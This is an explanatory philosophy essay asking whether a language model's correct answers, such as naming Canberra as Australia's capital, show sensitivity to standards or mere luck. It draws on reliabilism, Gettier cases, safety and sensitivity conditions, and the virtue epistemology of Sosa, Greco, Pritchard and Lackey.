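# Do language models' correct answers reflect sensitivity to standards, or luck?

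## What is being asked when a model's correct answer is called lucky?

A language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of human writing how text tends to continue, and then produces text of its own. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. If someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, it will almost certainly answer "Canberra", which is correct, though many people believe the capital is Sydney. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much credit the model deserves for this answer. Some think it has learned something about Australia, or at least about the evidence concerning Australia. Others think it has only reproduced what people usually write, and is right because people usually write the truth on this subject.

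Three systems simpler than a language model could all answer "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital. The guesser picks an Australian city at random. The copier gives the most common answer in its stored text and uses nothing else about that text. The tracker gives the answer best supported by acts of parliament, official gazetteers and reports of where the government sits, weighing each by how good it is as evidence. We can't tell from one reply which system produced it, so we have to ask what each would have said if things had been different.

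| Situation | Guesser | Copier | Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things as they are | Canberra, by chance | Canberra | Canberra |
| Most stored text says Sydney; official records stay the same | Any city | Sydney | Canberra |
| Parliament moves the capital to Adelaide; the system has the new act, but most stored text still says Canberra | Any city | Canberra | Adelaide |

A model that tracks standards may also rely on what most people write when it has no better evidence, since this is often decent evidence, but it stops relying on it when there is reason to.

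Guessing is common enough in real models to distort their test scores. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), which covers 23 models, estimates that lucky guesses make up roughly 12% of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and up to 57% on GPQA, a much harder set of science questions. Simple arithmetic gives figures of this size. Blind guessing among four options yields about one right answer for every three wrong ones. If a model gets 63 of 100 questions wrong, about 21 of its 37 correct answers should therefore be lucky guesses. This calculation assumes that every wrong answer was a guess. Some must come from settled error instead, which makes the share of lucky guesses smaller.

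### How a language model is made

The way developers build a model gives some guidance about which of the three systems it resembles, though less than people often suppose. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes the main steps. The model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units with numerical weights on the links between them. In pretraining, the network receives text from websites, books and other sources, often trillions of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that came next in the text would have had a higher probability. If the text reads "the capital of Australia is Sydney", the weights shift a little towards "Sydney", just as they would shift towards "Canberra" if the text named the right city, because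 nothing in this step checks whether the text is true.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on selected prompts with good replies, from which it learns the format and conventions of conversation.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, each reply gets a score, and the weights shift so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The score may come from human ratings, in which case "Canberra" does well if the raters believe it or look it up. It may also come from an automatic check, such as a program that compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or runs code the model has written. Under such a check, the right result scores well even when most people would have expected a different one.

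Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude from pretraining alone that a model must be a copier. This inference ignores the later stages of training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. A network trained to predict text about arithmetic might store a great many sums or might come to calculate, and we cannot tell which from the objective alone. A real model also cannot be a copier of the crudest kind, like the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary "Blockhead", a machine that converses by looking up replies in a giant table of every possible exchange. Models do memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity for this is limited, and they write sentences that appear nowhere in their training data.

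These points do not rule out a subtler version of the copying charge, which says that models do well on questions that resemble their training examples and fail on questions that don't. Millière and Buckner take this worry seriously because superficial changes to a task can make a model's performance collapse. They warn that a model may be right for the wrong reasons.

### Matching a standard and responding to it

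A standard, or norm, is whatever makes an answer correct or incorrect. Conformity is behaviour that matches a standard, whatever explains the match. Behaviour is norm-sensitive if it matches because the system responds to what the standard requires, and would change if the requirement changed. All three imaginary systems conform when they say "Canberra", but only the tracker is norm-sensitive. A real model's weights stop changing when training ends, so missing a later move of the capital doesn't count against it. A fair test would put the new act into the prompt, or examine what the model would have learned from different text.

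A reliable disposition is a stable tendency to give correct answers over a stated range of questions and conditions. The copier may well have one, which makes it the hard case. It might be right 99 times in 100 on ordinary geography but would do terribly on a list of popular misconceptions, so a claim of reliability has to include the range. A performer earns epistemic credit when it is right because of its own competence, meaning a disposition to succeed that belongs to it and can explain its successes. The idea comes from an intuition about people that Pritchard (2012) states in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*: when someone knows something, her being right should be the product of her cognitive ability.

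A model can conform to a rule without distinguishing it from incidental habits, but sensitivity to a norm requires that distinction. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a newcomer model joined a group of other models discussing exam questions. The group shared its reasoning only with members whose messages followed an arbitrary, unstated rule, such as including a certain symbol. In some runs the group also had habits that nobody enforced: using a triangle sign, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". An added component helped the newcomer work out the rules, and one description from such a component made the symbol and all three habits compulsory. Systems that followed the real rule better also copied more of the unenforced habits, and they kept copying them under an explicit penalty. An observer who checked only for the symbol would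 have missed this. Because the newcomer was a small model and the rule was purely a convention, the result is little guide to how models answer questions about capitals or sums. It does show why a high rate of conformity isn't enough evidence that a system has identified what a standard requires.

### Two kinds of luck

People who call a correct answer lucky may have either of two complaints in mind. One is outcome luck, which means that the answer is correct by luck, given how the system produced it. Philosophers call this veritic luck, and *Epistemic Luck*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a simple example. A card player has to name the top card of a shuffled deck of 32. He thinks of the jack of hearts because he likes jacks, and the top card happens to be the jack of hearts.

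Capacity luck is luck in having the ability at all. The same article traces the point to Peter Unger, who observed in 1968 that this kind of luck does not destroy knowledge. If a bullet happens to miss the parts of a woman's brain that she needs for thinking, she is extremely lucky to be able to know anything, but she still knows that someone shot her. In a variant from Pritchard's *There Cannot Be Lucky Knowledge* (2013), a woman glances down just as a sniper fires and so lives to notice that her socks do not match. She was lucky to survive, but it was not luck that she was right about the socks, because she got a good look at them.

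A model's training data are a matter of capacity luck. If the developers had gathered worse text, the model would know less geography, just as a child would know less if their school had no atlas. Nobody infers from this that a child with an atlas is guessing. A model with excellent training data can also be right by luck. For example, it may have no information about when a small town opened its post office and still guess the right year. Evidence that a model was lucky in its training data therefore does not establish that its answer was lucky, or vice versa.

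Some philosophers doubt that luck in one's starting position is always harmless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hamid Vahid denies knowledge to people who could easily have lacked their justification. Its counterexample is a bank teller who happens to look up when a robber's mask slips. She could easily have been looking into her cash drawer, but she still knows who the robber is. This reply seems right, and it also applies to a model whose developers happened to include a good gazetteer.

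Judging outcome luck requires considering the method that produced the answer, not just the answer itself. Canberra's status as the capital is stable, so the sentence "Canberra is the capital" could not easily have been false, even when the guesser says it, but the guesser's method could as easily have given Perth. Pritchard discusses the same problem in arithmetic. Someone who settles sums by tossing a coin may arrive at 2 + 2 = 4, which could never be false, but the same method could as easily have given 5.

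It is harder to say whether the copier's answer is lucky. Pritchard (2015), in *Anti-Luck Epistemology and the Gettier Problem*, holds fixed the basis of a belief and asks whether that basis would lead to error in circumstances close to the actual ones. If the copier's basis is this particular body of text, its answer looks secure, since the text will still contain "Canberra". If the basis is whatever most people write, the answer looks less secure, because a wrong answer about Australia's capital is popular and most people could have written it instead.

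### Which standard?

"Correct" can also mean true, supported by evidence, valid or linguistically proper, and a model may be sensitive to one of these standards and not another. Truth depends on how the world is, while evidential support depends on the information available. Australia's capital is Canberra, but if a system is given a skilful forgery of an act that moves the capital to Adelaide, its evidence may support the false answer "Adelaide". An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the conclusion is false. "All national capitals lie on the coast; Canberra is a national capital; so Canberra lies on the coast" is valid, and a system that rejects the inference because Canberra lies inland has confused validity with truth. "The capital of Australia are Canberra" names the right city but is ungrammatical.

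The evidence for sensitivity varies across these standards and looks strongest for grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", modern models tend to favour "are" over "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner report a controlled test in which the models' training text contained only subjects and verbs that were next to each other. The models still made subjects and verbs agree in new sentences where many words came between them. A model that only copied common word sequences should have failed on those sentences.

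The results for validity are more mixed. Models judge arguments more accurately when the valid ones have believable conclusions and the invalid ones have unbelievable conclusions, a bias that people share. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models were highly accurate and confident when given true evidence, but responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. Irrelevant evidence lowered both accuracy and confidence, although it should have made no difference.

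Philosophers also consider standards of coherence. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) ask whether such norms apply to language models at all. A model that names Canberra as Australia's capital in one sentence and Sydney in the next would breach a coherence norm, regardless of which city is the capital.

### Answers without beliefs

Philosophical definitions of luck concern a person's belief, and whether language models have beliefs has long been disputed. Goldstein and Levinstein take a middle position, defending the idea that models have inner states that represent the world but regarding the case for full beliefs and desires as undecided. One can ask whether a model's answer is lucky without settling this dispute. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees in a room at 20 degrees is right by luck, and one can show this by warming the room, without asking whether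 thermometers have beliefs. Similarly, one can ask whether a model's answer "Canberra" is true, what produced it, and how it would change if the grounds for it changed. *The Polite Liar* (2025) holds that one can assess an output's epistemic standing in this way, without attributing mental states to the system. An output that does well on such an assessment may still fall short of knowledge in the full sense. How far short depends on how knowledge is defined, and *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) found that research on language models uses the word inconsistently.

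Some philosophers think that no such separation is possible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, argue that words get their meaning from speakers' intentions, and that the outputs of large language models (LLMs) therefore mean nothing. If they are right, the model's "Canberra" is neither true nor false, so it can't be correct by luck. Others, such as Mandelkern and Linzen, reply that words can refer through their history, so a model's "Canberra" could name the city because the people who wrote the training text used the word that way. Even someone who rejects this reply can assess the sentence as its reader understands it, and on that reading it is true.

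Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny the separation from the opposite side, holding that a question about a model's answers is already a question about its beliefs. As Millière and Buckner report their view, we are entitled to say that models answer questions, and answering makes sense only together with the beliefs and intentions behind it. They could still accept every row of the table above, since it records only which answer each system would give.

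Other objections concern what it takes to be subject to a norm. Hernandez Flowerman argues that if a norm governs belief, then language models cannot have beliefs. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) attributes the rule-following to the human reader, who interprets the model's text as a move within a practice. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that taking part in norms requires experience, intentionality and accountability, and that people merely use models within their own practices. These arguments apply most directly to norm-responsibility, which means recognising oneself as bound by a standard and answerable for breaches of it. A tracker could lack norm-responsibility and still change its answer to "Adelaide" on the day the act passed.

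## When does a reliable disposition earn epistemic credit?

The copier may answer 99 out of 100 ordinary geography questions correctly, and philosophers disagree about whether such a record, judged by the standard of truth, earns it any credit. They have had much the same dispute about people since the 1960s, when they began to ask whether forming a true belief in a reliable way is enough to make it knowledge.

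The traditional view was that knowledge is justified true belief, where "justified" meant having good reasons. Edmund Gettier upset this view in 1963 with cases like this one from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*. Smith has very good evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones turns out not to own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and he has good reasons for it, yet he doesn't know it, because he is right by coincidence.

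In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed the account of justification now called process reliabilism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) sets out. On this account, a belief is justified if the process that caused it is reliable, meaning that most of the beliefs it produces are true. Seeing, remembering and careful reasoning count as reliable, unlike guesswork and wishful thinking. Goldman gave no exact threshold, but the share of true beliefs has to be well above one half. The believer doesn't need to be able to give any reasons for the belief.

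Whether a belief is justified depends on what caused it, even when the believer has good grounds. Suppose a woman sees a blue jay in her back yard, which gives her excellent grounds for believing there is an animal there. If she believes this only because a notorious liar told her so, her belief is unjustified, because her grounds did not produce it.

Goldman set separate conditions for inferred beliefs. The inference must be conditionally reliable, meaning that it yields mostly truths when it starts from truths, and the beliefs it starts from must themselves be justified. He was writing about beliefs within one mind, but the idea extends loosely to a language model, whose starting material is what other people wrote. A copier that passes on the most common answer is conditionally reliable. Its answers about capitals are therefore justified if the people who wrote about capitals were mostly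 well informed, but its answers about popular misconceptions are not, because the people it copies were misinformed.

### Norman, Truetemp and Temp

Many philosophers think that this gives credit too easily. In 1980 Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant. Norman has no evidence about whether such powers exist or whether he has one. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York City, with no accompanying vision or feeling. BonJour held that Norman's belief is unjustified, however reliable its source, because Norman has no reason of his own to trust that source.

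Like Norman, a language model produces the answer "Canberra" with no record of where it came from, but the model has access to evidence about its own reliability. Its training text may well discuss how often chatbots make mistakes, and a developer can put its test scores into the prompt. If Norman's problem is that he lacks such evidence, a model can avoid that problem if it uses the evidence it is given.

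One reliabilist reply to BonJour came from Goldman, who later suggested that people keep mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, and that Norman's power sounds too much like extrasensory perception, which is on the bad list. This explains why Norman's belief seems unjustified to us, but it doesn't establish that it is. If Goldman is right about how we judge, our first reactions to chatbots are also weak evidence, because they will depend on whether we have listed believing a chatbot as a good or bad way of forming beliefs.

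Jack Lyons holds that a belief that doesn't rest on inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning together with innate constraints, as eyesight does. We naturally imagine that Norman got his clairvoyance suddenly, from radioactive waste or a surgeon's prank. Pretraining is at least a kind of learning, and the network's design constrains that learning from the start, so a model might do better than Norman by this test.

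Olsson's *Reliabilism* lists Keith Lehrer's Truetemp case beside clairvoyance among the standard objections to reliabilism. Without Mr Truetemp's knowledge, a surgeon implants a device in his head that accurately measures the temperature and causes him to have thoughts about it. He accepts these thoughts without wondering where they come from, and one day he correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp has correct information but doesn't know that it is 104 degrees, because he has no idea whether thoughts of this kind are correct.

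Researchers can do something similar to a language model by altering some of its weights so that it gives a new answer to one question, such as which football club Lionel Messi plays for. Fierro and colleagues describe proposals for judging such edits by related facts as well. A successful edit should also change the model's answers about which league Messi plays in and which country he lives in. If the model names a club in Miami but still gives Paris as his home, its new answer is correct but disconnected from its related answers about him.

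Pritchard argues that a disposition counts as a cognitive ability only if it is reliable and suitably integrated with the person's other ways of forming beliefs. His example is a chicken-sexer who can reliably tell male chicks from female ones but can't say how. Many philosophers credit her with knowledge, but they would be much less inclined to do so if two chicks looked exactly alike to her while her special skill led her to believe that they differed. By this measure, a model's inability to explain an answer counts against the model less than a conflict between that answer and its other answers.

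In Pritchard's own example, a man called Temp forms true beliefs reliably, but not through any ability of his. Temp forms his beliefs about a room's temperature by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is broken and its reading wanders at random, but whenever Temp looks, a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room matches the reading. Temp's beliefs are therefore always true. Pritchard denies that Temp knows the temperature, because the helper makes the temperature match Temp's beliefs, when his beliefs should respond to the temperature.

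Language models are not usually like Temp, because the facts don't usually change to match their answers. But this could happen on a small scale. If a chatbot kept telling people, falsely, that a music program could open a certain kind of file, the program's makers might get so many complaints that they added the feature. The chatbot would then be right, and would go on being right, but its accuracy would be due to the programmers. Similarly, a model would get a perfect score on an exam if a developer used the model's own answers to write the answer key.

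### Being right because of an ability

Ernest Sosa's account of credit starts from performances in general. An archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target because of the skill. Suppose a skilled archer shoots well, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back into the bullseye. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because the second gust explains why it hits. Sosa applies the same terms to beliefs. A belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if it comes from a competence, and apt if it is true because of that competence.

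Sosa calls apt belief animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge also requires aptly grasping that one's belief is apt, as when an archer can tell which shots are within her range. Norman and Truetemp might have only animal knowledge. For a language model, the nearest thing to reflective knowledge would be a good estimate of which of its answers are right. Fierro and colleagues mention a similar proposal to use a model's probabilities as a kind of justification if they are well calibrated, so that answers given 90 per cent probability are right about 90 per cent of the time.

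Sosa also distinguishes the skill behind a successful performance from the performer's condition and the situation. An archer doesn't lose her skill when she is drunk or when the lights go out. Similarly, a model that answers badly when set to choose its words almost at random may still have the competence it shows under normal settings. But we can't excuse every failure this way. If a model is right only when a question has its usual wording, we should describe its competence more narrowly.

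John Greco treats knowledge as success through ability, meaning that someone knows something when her ability explains why she is right. Many causes contribute to any success, and on his view, which of them explains it depends partly on what is unusual and on what interests us. When a house burns down, we blame the spark, though the fire also needed oxygen. It is unclear how to apply this to a chatbot. An engineer comparing two models trained on the same text might credit the better network for a correct answer, while a librarian comparing two collections of text might credit the text for the same answer.

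Pritchard, in *Virtue epistemology and epistemic luck*, calls views like Greco's "robust virtue epistemology". These views handle Gettier's cases by requiring that a belief be true because of the believer's ability, not just that the believer have both a true belief and the ability. In one of the cases, Smith reasons competently to a true belief, but it is true because of where Brown happens to be.

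Another of Pritchard's examples shows why the account has to include ability. Alvin has a brain lesion that makes him believe he has a brain lesion. He could not be wrong about this, but he is right in spite of his cognitive abilities. A somewhat similar case arises if developers fine-tune a model to state that they have fine-tuned it. The fine-tuning both makes the statement true and causes the model to produce it, so the model needs no ability to find out about its own history.

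Pritchard thinks ability is not enough for knowledge either. He uses the case of Barney, who sees a barn and believes that it is a barn, not realising that nearly everything else in the area that looks like one is a painted façade. Barney's eyesight explains his success as well as it would in an ordinary case, but he could very easily have looked at a façade. Pritchard concludes that Barney doesn't know that he is seeing a barn. Sosa disagrees and allows him animal knowledge. Jennifer Lackey objects that people learn much from others with little skill of their own, which suggests that the robust view requires too much ability.

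Pritchard therefore requires that the true belief be the product of the person's cognitive ability and that it be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false. Carter recounts in *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* that Pritchard had earlier tried requiring only safety.

Broncano-Berrocal (2014), in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology*, argues that the ability and safety conditions together still do not guarantee the right direction of fit. Suppose Temp has excellent eyesight and a thermometer with a hard-to-read dial. His skill at reading dials contributes to his success, and the hidden helper still makes that success safe, but he is no closer to knowing the temperature. Meeting both conditions is not enough if the ability has nothing to do with the safety.

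Suppose a language model writes mathematical proofs and a separate program checks every step, so that only correct proofs reach the reader. The model has shown some ability in finding these proofs, but the reader can rely on them because of the checker. The model and the checker together seem to deserve full credit for the result. To find out how much credit the model deserves by itself, we would have to look at the proofs the checker rejected.

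### Safety and sensitivity

Philosophers have two main ways of stating the idea that a belief is not true by luck. Robert Nozick's condition is known as sensitivity. Write B(p) for "the person believes p", ¬ for "not", and □→ for "if the first were so, the second would be so". The two conditions are then:

- **Sensitivity:** ¬p □→ ¬B(p). If p were false, the person would not believe p.
- **Safety:** B(p) □→ p. If the person were to believe p, p would be true.

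For a language model, we can replace "believes p" with "answers p". Sensitivity and safety both hold the method of forming the belief fixed. They concern different situations, even though they sound equivalent. To judge sensitivity, we consider the nearest situation in which p is false, however different it is from the actual one, whereas to judge safety, we look for errors in situations close to the actual one.

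Under both conditions, a belief can be true by luck even if it was very likely to be true. Pritchard illustrates this with the case of Lottie, who holds a ticket in a lottery with very long odds. After the draw, but before hearing the result, she concludes from the odds alone that her ticket has lost. She is right, but she doesn't know that it has lost. She would have known if she had read the numbers in a reliable newspaper, even though a misprint is more likely than a win. If her ticket had won, she would still have believed from the odds that it had lost, and very little would have had to change for it to win. A language model that answers "no" when asked whether a particular ticket won is in the same position, even if it gives "no" a probability of 99.9999 per cent.

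Requiring sensitivity seems to rule out some ordinary knowledge about things one hasn't checked. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his block of flats and a few minutes later believes that it is in the basement. He seems to know this. But his belief is not sensitive, because he would still have believed that the bag was in the basement if it had snagged in the chute. His belief is safe if the bag could not easily have snagged.

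Models are often in Ernie's position. If parliament had moved Australia's capital this morning, a model with no access to the news would still answer "Canberra", and so would most Australians. If knowledge required sensitivity to events that recent, nearly everyone would lack it. If parliament had instead chosen a different site a century ago, people would have written about that capital ever since, and even the copier would give the right answer, so sensitivity on that timescale doesn't distinguish the copier from the tracker.

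Safety has its own difficulty with truths that could not have been false. The man who gets 2 + 2 = 4 by tossing a coin passes the safety test as written above, because there is no situation in which he wrongly believes that 2 + 2 is 4. On the usual reading of □→, he also passes the sensitivity test, because there is no situation in which 2 + 2 is not 4.

Pritchard's remedy is to count every belief the method might have produced in similar circumstances, including beliefs in other propositions. The widened condition is that if the person were to form any belief q in this way, q would be true. The coin-tosser fails this condition because the coin might have given the wrong answer, 5.

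We need the wider test for models for the same reason. Suppose a model answers "true" whenever a statement sounds like confident mathematics. It answers "true" when asked whether there are infinitely many prime numbers. That statement could not have been false, so the answer passes the narrow test. The wider test also includes false statements in the same style, such as "there are finitely many even numbers", and the model fails because it calls those true as well.

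### How should we describe the method?

The wider test depends heavily on what counts as the same method. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia in 100 different wordings, and it answers "Canberra" 97 times. They then ask it 100 questions about the capitals of countries whose best-known city is not the capital, such as Canada, Turkey and Switzerland, and it gets only 60 right. Whether its first answer, "Canberra", was safe depends on whether the method includes answering this wider class of questions or only the one about Australia.

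| Description of the method | Record | Verdict on "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| Answering this exact wording, with random choice switched off | The same correct reply each time | Safe, but trivially |
| Answering any wording of the question about Australia | 97 of 100 | Depends on how easily the 3 failing wordings could have come up |
| Answering questions about capitals that are not the best-known city | 60 of 100 | Unsafe |

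The middle row has no simple verdict because safety depends on which wordings fail, not on the percentage that do. If the three failures came from everyday wordings, such as "Australia's capital?", the model could easily have erred. Pritchard holds that we tolerate no errors in such close circumstances, so the answer was unsafe despite the 97 correct answers. If all three wordings began with a long false story about Sydney's parliament, the errors are more remote and matter less.

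Reliabilists have to say which description of a belief-forming process determines its reliability. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman illustrate it with a man named Smith, who looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree near his house. His process can be described as vision, as perception, or as looking at maples in good light, and each of these processes has its own success rate.

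Some philosophers look to psychology for the answer. James Beebe proposes starting with the broadest description of the information processing and dividing it into narrower classes until no further division makes a statistical difference. In the example, the model answers questions about Australia correctly much more often than questions in the wider class, so we separate them. If the three failures all mention Sydney's parliament, we separate those too. This leaves one class with 97 right answers out of 97 and another with none out of 3. The answer "Canberra" now belongs to a perfectly reliable class, but only because we have sorted the right answers from the wrong ones. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson object that Beebe's method can in this way reduce being reliable to being right.

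Lyons identifies the process with the algorithm the mind actually uses, plus any conditions that affect how it runs. Applying this to a model would mean finding out how it arrived at its answers. The model may have stored Australia's capital, and may name a country's best-known city only when it has no capital stored. If so, its mistakes about Canada and Turkey come from a different process and don't make "Canberra" a lucky answer. But if the same process produced both "Canberra" and "Toronto", the mistakes do make "Canberra" lucky.

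Others rely on common sense. When psychologists ask people to name an object, nearly all of them choose a word of intermediate generality, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". Olsson suggests that people agree in the same way when they describe how someone formed a belief, and experiments by Martin Jönsson support him. This helps less with language models, because the natural description, "they asked the chatbot" or "the chatbot answered", covers both the 97 and the 60.

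Goldman replies that we can often do without a precise description. A man who watches his friend sink more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots can see that she has a reliable technique, even if he can't describe it. That seems fair when the shots resemble one another. But the model has two very different success rates, and the verdict depends on which one we choose.

Matthew Frise points out that a process can be more reliable at one time than at another. Weather forecasting, for example, has become more reliable. A model's answers about who holds which public office become less accurate after its training ends, but the model itself hasn't changed, so it would be odd to say that its competence decayed. A claim that a model is reliable on such questions should therefore include a date.

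### Are correct answers Gettier cases?

Another complaint is that a model's correct answers are Gettier cases. The training text contains good evidence that Canberra is the capital of Australia, including acts of parliament and official gazetteers. But according to this complaint, the model answers "Canberra" only because that word tends to come next, so its true answer has nothing to do with the evidence.

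The model described in the charge is more like the woman who has seen a blue jay but believes the liar than like Smith in the Gettier case. Smith did base his belief on his evidence about Jones, and his bad luck came afterwards. If the charge is right, the model's answer was never justified, and a guarantee against luck would not make it justified.

The claim that evidence plays no part also needs qualifying. In 1967 Goldman suggested that a person knows something only if the fact helps to cause the belief in an appropriate way. Smith fails this test because Brown's being in Barcelona had no effect on Smith's belief. A model does better, because Parliament's choice of Canberra led officials and then many others to write that it was the capital, and their writing shaped the weights. Researchers can investigate which documents shape a given answer.

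The right sort of cause is still not enough, as Goldman came to accept because of cases like Barney's. A real barn causes Barney's belief. Similarly, the facts about Canberra might cause a model's answer even though the model would have named the wrong city for most similar countries. The problem here is that the model discriminates poorly among cases, and we can measure that without determining what role the evidence played.

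True Gettier cases can arise for language models too. Suppose a chatbot searches for the year in which a village church was built. It finds a careful history of a church with the same name in another county and answers "1874". By coincidence, both churches date from 1874. The chatbot used evidence sensibly but was right by luck. If most correct answers came about this way, models would do very badly whenever there was no such coincidence.

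### Do people think that language models know things?

Fierro and colleagues asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, to rate five definitions of knowledge from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 counts as agreement here. The researchers also asked whether language models know things now, and whether they could in theory.

| | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
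|---|---|---|
| Agree that knowledge comes from intellectual virtue | 62% | 57% |
| Agree that knowledge is justified true belief | 47% | 57% |
| Language models know things now | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Language models could know things in theory | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

These percentages come from small samples. The 34 per cent of computer scientists who said yes about present models were about 13 people. The survey also dates from 2024, when models were much weaker than today's. The survey is better evidence of disagreement than of what either profession thinks.

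The popularity of intellectual virtue also supports Sosa and Greco less than it seems to, because Fierro and colleagues take their definition from Linda Zagzebski, who understands virtue partly in terms of motives. Their version for models requires the cause of the model's belief to be "motivated only by truthfulness". Sosa doesn't require this kind of motive. His archer may be shooting for prize money, and her shot is still apt if her skill explains why it hit the target.

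Whether an answer counts as knowledge can depend on the definition. Fierro and colleagues asked a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. Its first answer doesn't count as knowledge under a strict definition, which requires a belief to fit with everything else the model accepts, but it does under a looser one that requires only that the belief mostly leads to correct predictions. The first definition seems too strict, since plenty of people who know that platypuses are mammals would also say, if asked quickly, that mammals don't lay eggs.

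The most useful idea in their paper for ability accounts is a test for guessing, which they credit to Biran and colleagues. Biran's group excluded facts that a model could predict even when the question lacked an essential part. If a model still names the right city when the question omits the country, its answer to the full question shows little about its ability. Such a test doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs or motives.

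L. A. Paul, a philosopher, and Ilker Yildirim, a cognitive scientist, give models a more limited kind of credit, which they call instrumental knowledge. They take a model's appropriate outputs as evidence that it has worked out the structure of its task, and they think this structure may reflect causes and things in the real world. If so, a model might also have some of the "worldly" knowledge that people have. In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson reject the proposal, partly because it treats language models as agents when they are only models.

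Even if Goddu and colleagues are right about agency, we can still ask whether a system's competence explains its successes, as we can with a chess program. The copier poses a bigger problem for instrumental knowledge, because it also produces appropriate outputs over a wide range of questions. Such outputs support the claim that a model has learned the structure of its task only if a system that hadn't learned it would fail on the same questions.

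In Juan Durán's computational reliabilism, the user gets the credit. He developed it with Nico Formanek for computer simulations, whose calculations are often too long for anyone to follow, and later applied it to medical AI. He argues that a scientist can be justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process. Her grounds for thinking it reliable include checks on the code, comparisons with measurements, tests of whether small changes greatly alter the results, the record of similar simulations, and expert judgement. Someone who carefully tests a chatbot before relying on it may be justified in the same way, even if the chatbot is like Truetemp and knows nothing.

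### Achievement without effort or value

Greco and Sosa treat knowledge as a kind of achievement, and Kieval's *Artificial achievements* (2023) argues that machines can have achievements of their own. Kieval's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Kieval argues that the win has the essential features of an achievement as Gwen Bradford defines them in her book *Achievement* (2015), and that it belongs to the program itself. Systems like AlphaGo often succeed by methods that their designers can't explain, which makes it harder to give the designers all the credit.

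Bradford requires that an achievement be difficult and that the person bring it about competently. Both requirements are hard to apply to machines. She explains difficulty in terms of effort, and it isn't obvious that a program makes any. She also takes competence to involve having enough justified true beliefs about how one's actions bring about the result, so anyone who uses her account to show that a machine deserves epistemic credit must first settle whether it has justified beliefs. Sosa's account is easier to apply, because it requires only that a skill explain the success.

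The requirement that achievements be difficult also fits ordinary knowledge badly. Someone who glances out of the window and sees rain knows without effort that it is raining. Most Australians can name their capital just as easily. If credit required effort, people would get none for most of what they know, so credit theorists have good reason to drop this part of Bradford's account when they call knowledge an achievement.

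Kieval also raises a problem about value. Credit theorists often say that knowing something is better than merely being right about it, because achievements are worth having for their own sake. Bradford thinks achievements are valuable because they exercise distinctively human capacities. If AlphaGo's win is an achievement even though it didn't exercise those capacities, then some achievements may lack this kind of value. A model's answer could then earn credit in Sosa's sense and be no better, in itself, than a lucky one. A competent model would still be more useful than a lucky one, because it is more likely to get the next question right.

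Reflective knowledge faces an objection about how people learn that they are reliable. Jonathan Vogel describes a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her fuel gauge without any evidence that it works. Each time she looks at it, she concludes that the tank is as full as the gauge shows, and so that the gauge was right on this occasion. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Each step looks acceptable by reliabilist standards if the gauge works, but she hasn't tested the gauge, because nothing she did could have revealed a fault.

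When a language model grades its own answers by answering the same questions again, the repetition can reveal useful information about how much its answers vary. But a mistake it makes every time, such as answering that Sydney is the capital of Australia, will be marked correct. Checking the answers against an official gazetteer, or any other source that doesn't share the model's mistakes, could expose the error.

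## Is credit lost when the ability was copied from other people?

A language model learns most of what it can do from text that people wrote, and people also learn from one another. Most Australians who can name their capital heard it from a teacher or read it somewhere, and few have checked. If all the credit for a model's true answer goes to the people it learned from, these Australians may deserve no credit for theirs either.

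### The visitor to Chicago

Jennifer Lackey thinks that people often know things without deserving credit for being right, and that it is therefore a mistake to explain knowledge in terms of credit, as Sosa and Greco do. She first argued for this in *Why we don't deserve credit for everything we know* (2007). In one of her examples, a man called Morris arrives at a Chicago railway station and asks the first adult he sees where the Sears Tower is. The passer-by, who happens to have lived in Chicago all her life, correctly tells him that it is two blocks east, and he believes her without hesitation. Morris seems to know where the tower is, but he is right mainly because the passer-by knows Chicago.

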